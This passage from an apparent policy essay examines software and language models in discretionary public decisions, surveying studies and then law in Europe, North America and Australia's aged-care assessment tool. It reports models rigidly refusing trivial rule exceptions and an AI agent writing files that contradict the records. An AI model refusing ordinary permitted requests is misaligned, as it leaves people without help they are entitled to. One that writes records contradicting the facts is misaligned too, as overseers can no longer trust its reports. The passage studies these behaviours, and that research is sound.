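Part of the 2019 argument still holds. Deciding one case changes how an official approaches the next, but a trained language model carries nothing over between cases unless the agency adds past decisions to its instructions or retrains it. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, suggest that generative AI could make discretion "more reflexive and context-sensitive", but they mean the discretion of officials who question and refine its answers.

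### How language models handle discretionary cases

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether models bend rules. They gave 13 models and 303 people in the United States ten scenarios, each with a policy and a request that broke it by a larger or smaller amount. In one, a welfare counsellor can give same-day food stamps only to families with a monthly income of $150 or less, and other families may wait up to 45 days. When the family's income was $151, 79% of people gave out the stamps immediately.

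The models almost always refused, often regardless of how small the breach was. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and severity, and less often than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, in 48. Telling models to reason within an ethical theory made little difference. When asked to think about consequences, GPT-4o declined to spend one cent over a friend's $10 limit on flour for a birthday cake, because the friend might be upset.

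Further training worked much better. Training on 50 people's answers with their explanations cut the average gap between GPT-4o's refusal rate and people's from 43 percentage points to 16, while training on yes-or-no answers alone cut it only to 29. Models trained on one scenario also moved closer to people's judgements in the others. So the rigidity comes partly from how companies train the models, and an agency could change it.

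It is less clear that an agency should copy these 303 people. They were not officials, and nothing in the scenario gave the welfare counsellor the power to waive the limit. An official who handed out the stamps might have acted unlawfully, and a model that refused might have been right.

A similar doubt applies to an experiment comparing GPT-5 with judges. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a car-accident case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. The task was to choose between Kansas law, which capped the victim's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which would let her recover the full $750,000. In some versions a strict rule settled the choice, and in others a looser standard pointed to the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 chose what the experimenters considered the correct law in all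 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, and the shortfall was larger under the loose standard. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her losses. They also think the standard may have allowed judges to act on that view, in which case some of the "errors" were lawful discretion. Two of Meta's Llama 4 models and the older GPT-4o showed a similar tendency not to apply the cap, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not. Models were becoming stricter in following rules, at least up to those two. To find out whether a model can exercise discretion lawfully, an agency would have to test it with a real hardship clause in its instructions and compare its answers with those of officials who hold that power.

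The study that comes closest to testing models against real officials concerns homelessness services. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two models rank St. Louis households by vulnerability, using the households' answers to official questionnaires. Two runs of the same model on the same households agreed at between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The models' rankings had almost no relationship to the official vulnerability scores. For single adults, one model's rankings predicted who received intensive help slightly less well than the main official score did, and the other's were little better than chance. For families and young people, neither the models' rankings nor the official scores predicted this well.

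The researchers could use only small models for this task because the data had to stay on their own computers, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. But an agency with equally sensitive files might face the same restriction. The caseworkers' choices also depended on which housing was available, and nobody knows whether those choices were good.

### Checking for consistency and unequal treatment

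A model that ranks claimants by comparing two at a time can contradict itself within a single run. It might put Anna ahead of Ben, Ben ahead of Carla, and Carla ahead of Anna. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measure this with a coefficient from the 1940s,

ζ = 1 − T / T_max,

where T is the number of circular groups of three and T_max is the largest number possible. Five claimants form ten groups of three, of which at most five can be circular, so two circular groups give a ζ of 0.6. In a long list, ζ is close to 1 minus four times the share of groups that are circular. A separate measure, Kendall's τ, compares two runs by subtracting the share of pairs they order differently from the share they order the same way.

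A model can do better on one measure than on the other. In tests on homelessness and emergency-room cases, a Llama model was the most consistent within a run, but a Qwen model produced the most stable rankings from one run to the next. An agency that checked only consistency within a run could choose a model that ranks Anna differently on Monday and Tuesday. Neither measure detects bias that is perfectly consistent.

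Bias is also easy to miss. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models 600 invented requests for help with medical costs, rent or education, with names that suggested the claimant's race and gender. The models slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants when rating requests one at a time, but put Asian claimants slightly behind white ones when ranking requests side by side. When dividing $10,000 between requests that were identical except for the name, most models gave everyone the same amount, and the average racial gap was $36. The gap rose to $121 when the requests also described different situations, as real claims do. An agency that tests for bias only by swapping names in otherwise identical files may therefore underestimate it.

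How claimants explained their need mattered far more. People who blamed an outside cause, such as losing their job after weak sales, received $469 more on average than people who blamed their own choice. Those who mentioned something stigmatised, such as drinking, received a further $691 less, but got $795 more if they added that they were in treatment. Lukk notes that this resembles how the public judges who deserves help, and is concerned about models reproducing it. These were appeals for donations, not claims under a statute, but the results suggest that software could reward people who ask well, as officials do, and give less to someone who is in treatment but doesn't think to mention it.

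More concrete records may reduce the risk of bias. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models showed nearly three times as much bias when given vague descriptions of students as when given concrete measures. A benefits agency could give the model dated payslips and records of rent arrears instead of a note that someone is "struggling".

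### Recognising an exception and having the authority to grant it

As a volunteer receptionist, Zacka could recognise an urgent case, but a case manager decided whether to see the person. Software could likewise identify exceptional cases and leave the decision to an official. An agency can test how well the software recognises these cases, but skill at recognising them does not give it the authority to grant exceptions. That authority comes from the law and carries a duty to give reasons and to answer for the result.

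Language models are still uneven at recognizing what matters in a case. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that models could trace themes through a family's case notes but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) studied what AI agents, language models that can take actions such as writing files, do after they come across a problem. They built four fictional workplaces, including a hospital planning its staffing and a city dividing a budget, and hid unresolved matters within the team's authority in the files. Ten models were told to look at the files and "see what needs doing". Nine of them named at least one such matter in 59% of their runs but worked on one in only about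 3%. In roughly a third of the runs, those nine wrote that they needed an instruction, which is reasonable for an assistant without clear authority. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on a problem in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Most of the models were small or no longer current, so the rates will date quickly.

If an agent does act on its own, somebody has to supervise it. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies. Specialists in data protection or security could approve or veto a digital project when it started, used a new kind of data or entered a new stage. After approval, oversight generally stopped. Some project teams cut back their plans before the specialists saw them.

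This suits software that behaves the same way every day, but an agent makes new choices in each case. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents must watch them continuously, with tools designed around officials' own work, so that a person can be responsible for what an agent does. However, their interviewees said that staff in these departments often had heavy workloads and few digital skills, and saw such duties as a burden. The six interviewees were recruited through a course on AI and cannot represent German administration. They mostly described how earlier software was overseen, which shows where agencies are starting from.

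*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents may work too fast for anyone to follow, that emergency switches and rollbacks might fail, and that close supervision can take so many resources that there is no longer a reason to use an agent. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that without suitable safeguards, agents could end up "diffusing discretionary power away from human decision-makers". The software would then in practice be granting and refusing exceptions, even though nobody had decided to give it that authority.

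### Should software ever have the final say?

The main argument for keeping authority with a person is accountability. If an official refuses Carla, she can ask why, and a superior can correct or discipline the official. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept being judged by a machine that they cannot influence through appointments. This is a prediction about public opinion, and it is a weaker argument for a benefits office than for a court because claimants have no say in who their caseworker is.

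A system with published criteria could, however, be fairer than the officials an agency actually has. It could review every refusal, even when the person refused would never ask for an exception. Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that women are less likely to ask for exceptions, so officials who help only those who ask can create a gender bias without intending to. An agency can also test software by running the same case 200 times with different names and wording, which it cannot do with a caseworker. The agency would have to keep the tested version unchanged, given how quickly the results in *Confidently Wrong* changed.

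This argument is strongest where the criteria are precise. If an agency can publish a test that covers late wages, the exception becomes part of the rule. Software can apply the test to Anna and Ben alike, and the minister or agency head who adopted it can answer for it. Nobody foresaw a case like Carla's, so the published criteria would have to be something like "unreasonably harsh". The model would then be deciding what counts as unreasonably harsh, and publishing those two words would tell Carla little about why she lost. A person who can be questioned about that decision should make it, at least while the evidence on consistency and bias is this mixed.

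Software can still find such cases for the official. In the earlier example with invented figures, a rule fitted 200 people badly and officials helped 120 of them. Suppose that 50 of the other 80 never asked for help. Software that reads every refusal flags 40 of those 50, along with 400 people who have no good claim. If an official reads all 440 files at €30 each and judges them correctly, the agency spends €13,200 to find 40 people, or €330 per person. That is more than twice the €150 of hardship at stake in a late fee, but only about 3% of the €10,000 at stake when someone loses rent support.

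## Giving the official legal power to depart from the result

An official who receives Carla's file from the software still needs a legal basis for paying her. If a statute sets the income limit, the official must apply it as strictly as the program does, so the official can correct a mistake but must otherwise refuse Carla too. Telling staff to "override" bad results doesn't let them depart from the limit, because an agency cannot give them a power that the legislature never gave the agency.

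In what German lawyers call a bound decision, a claimant who meets the conditions gets the money and everyone else is refused, whether a person or a machine decides. A single word in the law can determine whether a decision is bound or discretionary. If the agency "must" refuse anyone over a set limit, a claimant who exceeds it gets nothing, but if it "may" refuse them, an official can lawfully pay that claimant.

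### Where a power to make exceptions comes from

The simplest source of this power is a statute that uses the word "may". UK law provides that the DWP may recover overpaid Universal Credit, so the department can also choose to waive a debt. For years claimants had little way of knowing when it would. Lecture notes by the barristers of FTB Chambers (2023) cite a High Court ruling that the department acted unlawfully by not publishing its internal policy on waiving overpayments. This discretion covers only recovery, so an official cannot use it to award the benefit to someone who does not qualify.

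A hardship clause gives officials a similar freedom under an otherwise strict statute. The Dutch student grants office, whose automation Bovens and Zouridis traced, works under one. Article 11.5 of the Student Finance Act 2000 lets the minister depart from the Act in particular cases if applying it would be seriously unfair, given the interest the Act protects. Anyone who uses the clause therefore has to ask what the rule is for, much as Aristotle's equitable person did.

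A clause's reach depends on its wording. Suppose Parliament lets officials disregard "wages earned in an earlier year" where counting them would cause hardship. This would help Anna but not Carla, whose extra income was an employer's overpayment. A clause that lets officials "depart from any provision of this Act where applying it would be unreasonably harsh" covers both women, as well as cases that nobody has thought of yet, but it also carries the risks of any wide power. The drafters must also decide who holds the power. A clause that only the minister may use does little for Carla unless caseworkers can refer her file to the minister.

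Sometimes a higher rule requires officials to make an exception. Under a proportionality test, the harm a rule does to a person must not be out of proportion to what the rule achieves. In *RR v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2019), the UK Supreme Court considered a regulation that cut housing benefit for tenants with a spare bedroom. RR needed a second bedroom because of his partner's severe disability. The court held that officials must disregard such a regulation when applying it would breach a claimant's human rights, unless an Act of Parliament leaves them no choice. Claimants must therefore show a breach of a human right, which is much harder than showing that a rule is a poor fit for their circumstances.

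Dutch courts can go somewhat further and decline to apply a statutory rule when a case has special circumstances that the legislature did not take into account. Carla might succeed on this ground, but Anna would fail if Parliament had debated late wages and decided to count them. Courts use the power sparingly, and for years they held that childcare benefit law left no room for weighing a family's circumstances.

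An official who can replace a decision may have none of these powers. The DWP can revise a benefit decision, and a tribunal can substitute its own, but both apply the same entitlement rules as the original decision-maker. They could ignore Anna's back pay only if that decision-maker could have. A government can also remove the power to replace a result, as Australia did for home-care assessors in its Aged Care Rules.

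### The rule against rigid policy

Agencies with discretion usually write policies so that their staff decide similar cases alike. A policy can become so firm that officials stop using their discretion. Courts in England and other common-law countries treat this as unlawful and call it fettering a discretion.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. A statute allowed the government to pay grants towards new industrial equipment, and the ministry had decided not to pay for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. Lord Reid accepted that a large authority could have a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, provided it would listen to "anyone with something new to say". The ministry had listened to British Oxygen, so the company lost.

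The rule therefore lets people argue for an exception but does not entitle them to one. It does not help with a bound decision, because the official has no discretion to fetter. Anna can rely on it only if the statute let the agency choose the limit and the agency set it at €20,000. Someone must then consider what she says about her late wages, but may still refuse her.

A more recent Court of Appeal judgment took a strict view of the duty to listen. The High Court had found that a public body unlawfully fettered its discretion, but refused a remedy because the outcome would very probably have been much the same. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal. According to the law firm Capsticks' *Discretion restated*, the judgment means there is no factor that a decision-maker may refuse to consider. FTB Chambers point out, however, that the policy document need not mention exceptions. An agency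 can lawfully publish an unqualified limit if its officials are in fact willing to depart from it.

Officials can apply even a hardship clause too rigidly. Section 25 of Canada's Immigration and Refugee Protection Act lets the minister exempt a person from the Act's requirements on humanitarian and compassionate grounds. Official guidelines said applicants had to show "unusual and undeserved or disproportionate hardship". In *Kanthasamy v Canada* (2015), an officer had treated those words as a test and refused a young Tamil man from Sri Lanka for not meeting it. The Supreme Court of Canada set the decision aside because the grounds in the statute were broader than that test. Officers could consult the guidelines, but had to weigh all the relevant facts together.

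### Rigid policy in code

The same reasoning should apply to a policy that an agency has turned into a program. Maxwell and Tomlinson, writing on English public law, see no difference in principle between a policy in a document and one in an algorithm. In practice, a rule-based program is more rigid because it applies the policy to whatever is in its data fields.

An agency that automates a discretionary decision therefore needs a way for claimants to mention things that its form does not ask about. A form that asks Anna only for her annual income gives her no way to do this. Someone also has to read what claimants write and have the authority to change the result. Maxwell and Tomlinson add that people may be unable to make a meaningful case without details of how the technology works. Anna would not think to mention that her wages came late if she did not know that the system counts income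 by the date of payment.

In *AI and Public Law*, the UK Supreme Court justice Philip Sales (2025) told government lawyers that automating a discretionary decision may be unlawful if the person who holds the power does not oversee it. In his view, an agency could defend its use of software by showing that a human decision-maker exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. He also wants people to remain involved as "safety-valves", particularly in welfare and social housing, where many people's livelihoods depend on the outcome.

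One of his suggestions is to use software for triage, with an official examining the cases it flags. This would help, but it would not satisfy the duty to listen, because the software can flag only what its designers or training data prepared it to recognise. It might not flag Carla's December overpayment, and she would still be entitled to have somebody consider it. It is less clear when this has to happen. An agency could argue that an automatic refusal is lawful as long as an official with full discretion will reconsider it on request. That argument is stronger for a late fee than for rent support.

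Sales also asks whether the agency may let software decide at all, a question that comes before fettering. If a statute gives a decision to a minister, courts allow the minister's officials to make it, but he warns that this permission may not extend to a machine. Parliament can settle the point in advance, as it did in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make the secretary of state's benefit decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. This makes the computer's decision legally valid but gives the computer no wider powers than an official would have had.

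But he does not regard consistency as a defect. English courts increasingly accept that people are entitled to have a public body follow its own policy, and software can help it do so.

### What software may decide alone

Some countries have instead written laws about which decisions an agency may fully automate. Germany's is among the strictest. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 January 2017, allows an authority to fully automate a decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). A margin of appreciation is room for the authority's own assessment, which courts review only lightly. Parliament amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes listed in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern*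 (2026) leave section 35a unchanged.

Few German agencies have used the permission. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) gives broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as the main practical examples. The broadcasting provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats the exclusion of discretion word for word.

Section 35a protects existing discretion but does not create any. Anna's claim involves an exact limit and no discretion, so a German legislature could allow a computer to refuse her without human involvement. Section 24 of the Act separately helps with corrections by requiring an authority that uses automation to take account of relevant facts the claimant provides that the automatic procedure would not have found. An official would have to look at Anna's second payslip, but her explanation about back pay would be legally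 irrelevant.

The section also gives a legislature that wants the savings from automation a reason to leave out hardship clauses. Suppose the legislature adds one to Anna's benefit. On a strict reading, every claim now involves discretion, and the agency can no longer fully automate any of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 200 bad fits, officials would have to decide the other 9,800 as well. Zouridis and colleagues saw the same pressure towards detailed, inflexible law in the Netherlands.

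One way around the problem, as in German tax law, is to make the exception a separate decision. A computer can assess the tax according to the exact rules. Under sections 163 and 227 of the tax code, officials can then reduce or cancel the amount if charging it would be inequitable in the individual case. In Anna's example, software could decide all 10,000 benefit claims, and an official could decide only the requests under the hardship clause.

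The tax and social security codes also have a more flexible test, which allows automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that a tax return goes to an official if the risk system flags it, a random check selects it, or the taxpayer asks for this in a special section of the form. Such a request is the most useful of the three for hardship, because it lets the taxpayer point out something that no risk rule covers.

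The line between bound and discretionary decisions is not always clear. A phrase such as "prevailing public interest" can leave an authority with only one lawful answer, which makes the decision technically bound, even though no ordinary program could work out that answer. Some scholars would exclude such decisions from automation too, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no support for this in the section's legislative history. Automation may be lawful where a decision is formally discretionary but the facts leave only one acceptable outcome. Internal guidelines that commit an authority to using its discretion in a fixed way are a borderline case. If a court accepted them as a reason for automating, an authority could remove its officials' discretion by writing strict guidelines, which the English rule on fettering forbids.

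An authority that automates a decision without permission acts unlawfully, but most scholars think the decision remains valid until somebody challenges it. If the decision required discretion and nobody exercised it, the defect is more serious and the decision could be void. People who do not appeal will mostly not benefit from this distinction.

Unlike the federal model, Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 does not exclude discretionary decisions from full automation. It requires regular checks of the algorithms and obliges authorities to offer non-digital advice and hearings. A government bill of July 2026, Bayerischer Landtag's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026), would add a general permission for fully automated decisions to the state's procedure act, also without excluding discretionary ones. In Austria, a ministerial draft that the Austrian Parliament (2026) published in March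 would create a legal basis for fully automated written decisions.

In Finland, whether an authority may automate a decision depends more on the case than on the wording of the statute. This rule took effect on 1 May 2023, after an ombudsman had criticised the tax administration for automating decisions without a clear legal basis. Under section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may automate a case if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. An official could thus judge whether Carla's circumstances amount to hardship, and the computer could then calculate the payment. A hardship clause would not stop the agency from automating ordinary claims.

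The Finnish authority must base automated decisions on processing rules that people have written in advance. Someone who loses must normally be able to ask for an internal review, which a computer may not decide. This means a person can correct Anna's record. But the reviewer could disregard her back pay only if the benefit law allowed it.

Sweden is far more permissive. Section 28 of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, lists automated decisions alongside those made by one official or several. It does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation or require a person to take part. Since July 2022 municipalities have also been able to automate many of their decisions. Authorities still have to give reasons and follow the benefit law, and they must correct a clearly wrong decision if they can do so quickly, simply and without disadvantage to any party. If a Swedish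 statute contained a hardship clause, the procedure act would not prevent an agency from letting software apply it.

### Laws that require a person

Other laws start from the person's right to human involvement or from the design of the software. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini compares such safeguards across Europe, the United States and China, using national reports and hypothetical cases. She finds that legal systems are converging on a common core of transparency, participation, reasons, traceable decisions, human supervision and the ability to challenge the outcome. Supervision can take place during design and testing, while the system runs, or when an official checks its output before issuing a decision.

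This classification describes when a person acts but not what they may lawfully do. In Austria, for example, an authorised official generally has to approve a written decision. Ferrari Zumbini accepts that the signature may be merely formal, but it gives the citizen somebody to hold responsible. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 goes further by confining AI to a supporting role and making the official solely responsible for the result. Ferrari Zumbini infers from this that officials must be free to override the software. They would still have to apply the statute, so an Italian official could reject a wrong calculation of Anna's income but could not waive the limit.

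She also proposes that officials who depart from a system's score should explain why, while those who agree with it can simply cite its criteria. This would make agreeing with the software less work than disagreeing. An agency could reduce this difference by also asking officials for reasons in a random sample of cases where they agreed.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has applied since May 2018 and covers simple programs as well as AI. Where a contract or the person's consent justifies an automated decision, the person can obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Public bodies usually rely instead on a national law that authorises the decision. Such a law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the article does not name human intervention as one of them. Finland's requirement of human review is one way to comply.

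The EU's Court of Justice widened the article's reach in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it when refusing a loan. By the same reasoning, an agency could not avoid Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the computer proposes. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer cite a commentator who thinks the ruling may weaken protection, because it is easier to prove that no human took part than how much a human relied on a score.

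In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the court ruled that a woman refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a bare formula would not be enough. The explanation could include how different data would have changed the result. If Anna learned that an income of €18,700 would have qualified, she could spot the duplicated payslip. Neither judgment gives anyone power to set aside a rule that the agency applied correctly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, so agencies should check the current text before relying on its details.

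The UK has replaced its version of the article. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026, allows organisations to automate significant decisions more freely unless the decisions use sensitive data, such as health information. A decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The organisation must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A person therefore gets involved only after the decision, and only if the claimant asks. The Act does not require this person to be able to waive the rule behind the decision, so it again guarantees Anna a correction at most.

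Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must ensure that this person has the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions let the overseer reject the system's output, but they don't add a power to make exceptions to the benefit law. If that law leaves the decision to an official's judgement and the software only advises, rejecting the advice can lead to a different lawful outcome. If the law sets a fixed income limit, rejecting the output can only correct an error.

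Benefits agencies do not have to comply with these duties yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A program that only executes rules written by people, like the one that refused Anna, will probably remain outside the Act because it does not meet the definition of an AI system.

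Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that has significant adverse effects on them. Its general start date was 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which have been postponed, so people may be unable to use it in benefits cases before December 2027. The article requires only an explanation, which could help someone prepare an appeal but would not change the result.

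Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019, and the government revised it in June 2025. Departments assess each system's impact and assign it to one of four levels, depending partly on how long its effects last and how reversible they are. At the two lower levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, people must intervene at specified points and a human must make the final decision. The directive instructs departments but does not amend any statute, so it does not give officials a new legal power to depart from a statutory rule. Section 25 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act lets an immigration officer exempt someone on humanitarian grounds, but an official who applies a fixed limit may have nothing to decide, even where the directive requires human involvement.

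In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to provide suitable human oversight of "high-impact" AI and, where appropriate, timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, and senior officials can waive them. The memorandum dropped an earlier requirement that agencies let people opt out of AI decisions in favour of a human where practicable. Ferrari Zumbini describes the change from the Biden to the Trump administration as a radical reduction in human oversight, though the memorandum keeps more than this suggests. Neither administration's version gave reviewers authority to depart from a statute, and only Congress can give them that authority.

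The table compares the position under each law in December 2026. "Other law" means that the power to make exceptions must come from elsewhere, such as a discretionary statute or a hardship clause.

| Law | In effect | Human role | Power over the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Since 2017 | An official decides where there is discretion | Exceptions only under other law |
| Finland, section 53e | Since May 2023 | An official assesses individual circumstances and decides reviews | Correction; exceptions only under other law |
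| Sweden, section 28 | Since July 2018 | None required | None from this section; a separate duty to correct clear errors |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Since May 2018 | Intervention on request, or other safeguards in national law | Correction; exceptions only under other law |
| UK Act of 2025, section 80 | Since February 2026 | Intervention on request | Correction; exceptions only under other law |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 for benefits | A trained overseer | Rejecting the output, but not the rule |
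| EU AI Act, Article 86 | August 2026, but probably unusable for benefits until December 2027 | None required | Explanation only |
| Canada's directive | Since 2019, revised June 2025 | A human makes the final decision at the two higher levels | Presence; corrections and exceptions only under other law |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Since April 2025 | Oversight, with review where appropriate | Correction; exceptions only under other law |

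An agency that wants someone to be able to help Carla therefore has to ask its legislature for a hardship clause or use a discretion it already has. It also has to make sure that the software can carry out the official's decision. If the payment system accepts only a corrected income figure, an official with full legal power to make an exception would still have to enter a false figure, which the Dutch clerks could do without any such power. The system needs a separate entry for exceptions, with the legal basis and the official's reasons, so that Carla's true income stays on the record and others can see why she was paid.

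## An override withdrawn: home-care assessment in Australia, 2025–2026

The software used by Australia's home-care assessors has a separate entry for overriding its result, with a prompt for the reason. But since 1 November 2025, the law has not let assessors use that entry to change how much ongoing help an older person gets at home.

On that day a new Aged Care Act took effect, and with it Support at Home, a national program that pays for services such as nursing, cleaning and help with showering. Assessors use the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire linked to an algorithm, to place each applicant on one of the program's eight funding levels. The assessors work for organisations that were awarded five-year government contracts. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a report by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), puts the total value of these contracts at A$1.5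 billion.

### From answers to a funding level

An assessor visits or telephones the applicant and asks about their health, mobility and circumstances. Officials told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that this can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, and that about 24% of assessments take place by telephone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor can also use any of 11 standard clinical tests, such as those for memory or mobility.

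The algorithm then works through three layers, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described in papers it released under freedom of information law. The first layer covers what the person can and cannot do. The second covers how well the person's needs are already met, so a woman whose daughter helps her shower every morning may get a lower level than a woman with the same disability who lives alone. The third adds "compounding factors" that make a person's case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and support. It consists of regression equations, formulas that give each factor a weight estimated from data.

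The assessor can also type notes. The algorithm does not use them, but they help the assessor write a support plan once the level is known. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority category. Finally, an assessment delegate, the official with the legal power to decide, approves the level.

Delegates approved 60,709 ongoing classifications in the March quarter of 2026, according to GEN Aged Care Data's *Support at Home Program*. In New South Wales, 514 of the 19,107 approvals were at level 6, compared with 2,774 at level 5 and 2,519 at level 7. There may be a good reason for the low number at level 6, but outsiders would need the whole algorithm to find it. A departmental email of October 2025 acknowledged that the Aged Care Rules set out the algorithm's first two layers but not the equations in the third, so applicants may be unable to work out their own level from the Rules.

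### Why assessors had to accept the result

Section 78 of the Act requires delegates to classify people by the criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 contains the criteria for each level. The department told assessment organisations that this section "does not allow for an ongoing classification different to the IAT Outcome". Delegates therefore have no discretion in choosing a level. A claimant could still ask a court how the Rules can bind an assessor to equations that the Rules do not contain, though the answer may lie in how the Rules refer to the tool.

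The override button stayed in the software so that assessors could recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a move into residential care. They could not use it to raise someone from level 3 to level 4. In prepared questions and answers, the department said that this also applied to First Nations people, although assessors should consider culturally appropriate tests for them. Another question was whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances, and the department answered it only by describing the three layers.

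From 1 November the department monitored how often assessors used the button. It planned to raise any use outside the guidance with their employers as part of contract management, taking a "supportive and educational approach" at first. An organisation that depends on a government contract has a strong reason to discourage its staff from using the button at all.

Many assessors had little warning. The department issued the new manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the change. It had promised an override in earlier guidance, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. But officials told the April hearing that the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, well over a year before the new manual came out.

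At the same hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of a delegate was if they could not override the tool. Julia Atkinson, a departmental official, answered that the delegate confirms that the answers are "an accurate representation" of the person. This check can catch mistakes before they affect anyone, but it only allows the delegate to correct answers. If the delegate finds every answer accurate, they have to approve the resulting level even when they think it is plainly too low.

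### What the trials could show

When people questioned the algorithm, the department usually replied that it was based on more than 22,000 assessments. Assessors carried out 22,002 of them in a three-month pilot that began in April 2023. In a trial a year earlier, with actors playing older people, assessors could override the tool.

The consultants Taylor Fry reviewed the pilot data. Their opinion mainly concerned using it to build a classification system that would run "alongside funding assessments" in 2024–25. They considered it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding. They said their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker, and they urged the department not to rely solely on their opinions.

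The pilot collected little data on some measures. Fewer than 3% of participants, or about 660 people, completed the depression scale or either of the two incontinence scales, probably because most did not meet the criteria for taking them. Very few people took the memory tests in the first half of the pilot. A sample of 22,002 is large enough to estimate how common problems combine, but it may contain few people with a particular rare combination, and an override matters most for those people.

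The department later added that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. Liao reports that the Senate heard evidence that nobody trialled the algorithm before it went live. Both claims can be true, because collecting answers to a questionnaire does not test what happens to people when the level calculated from those answers is final.

### Consistency against clinical judgement

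The government's main argument is that assessors used to treat similar people differently. Greg Pugh, a senior departmental official, told the April hearing that people with similar clinical needs often got "vastly different outcomes", depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors put about 20–25% of people on the top level of the old program, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. He also said some people had received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion of unspent funds in the old packages.

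The gap between 25% and 60% is large enough to make this a serious argument. Some of it might reflect older or sicker populations, and people may leave money unspent because they cannot find a care worker. The same figures would also justify stricter guidance or checks on assessors who often choose the top level, and they do not show that there should be no exceptions.

The government's other argument is about money. People who moved from the top level of the old program have annual budgets of A$63,758, and the department says funding is limited. If assessors could raise levels freely, costs would rise or other people would wait longer. Aged Care Insite reported that the Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, described the new system as faster and fairer and said assessors had completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026. Rae has also told parliament that the system contains no artificial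 intelligence. The audit office also calls the algorithm rules-based, but a fixed formula can limit an assessor's discretion as much as any AI model.

Critics say the formula often assesses people incorrectly. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during the ten-month wait the algorithm had assigned him. Some of the tool's designers have also called its results wrong. Motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move within months, became the best-known example of urgent need that the tool missed.

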